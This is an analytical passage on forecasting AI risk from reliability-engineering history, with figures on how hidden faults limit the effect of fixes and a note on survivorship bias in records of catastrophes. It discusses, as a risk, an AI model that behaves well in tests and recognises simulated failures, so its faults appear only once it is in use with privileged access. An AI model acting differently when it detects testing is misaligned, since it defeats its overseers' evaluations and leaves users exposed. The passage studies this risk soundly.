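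Hidden faults would also limit reliability growth. Fixes that are 70 per cent effective, the Department of Defense's average, can cut the failure rate to about a third if nearly all the faults show up in testing. If a model's good behaviour in tests hid the faults behind half of its failure rate, engineers could work only on the other half, and 65 per cent of the original rate would remain (1 − 0.5 × 0.7). The model would enter use with nearly twice the failure rate it would have had if the faults had shown up, even though its test record would look better.

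Engineers can surprise pilots with a simulated failure, as Boeing could have done with the MAX, but an AI model is harder to test this way because it might recognise the simulation. Faults that tests missed for this reason would cause harm after testing rather than during it. They might well appear first in the developer's internal use, where a model does real work with privileged access.

The choice of technologies is another source of error. Few people remember a test programme in which nothing went wrong, so a forecaster who draws on famous cases will probably overestimate how often people die during a technology's development.

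For the very worst outcomes, the bias is in the opposite direction. No historical record could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. The lack of such a case is therefore weak evidence that one is impossible. Near-misses would leave survivors to record them, so a forecaster worried about AI could learn more by counting near-misses.
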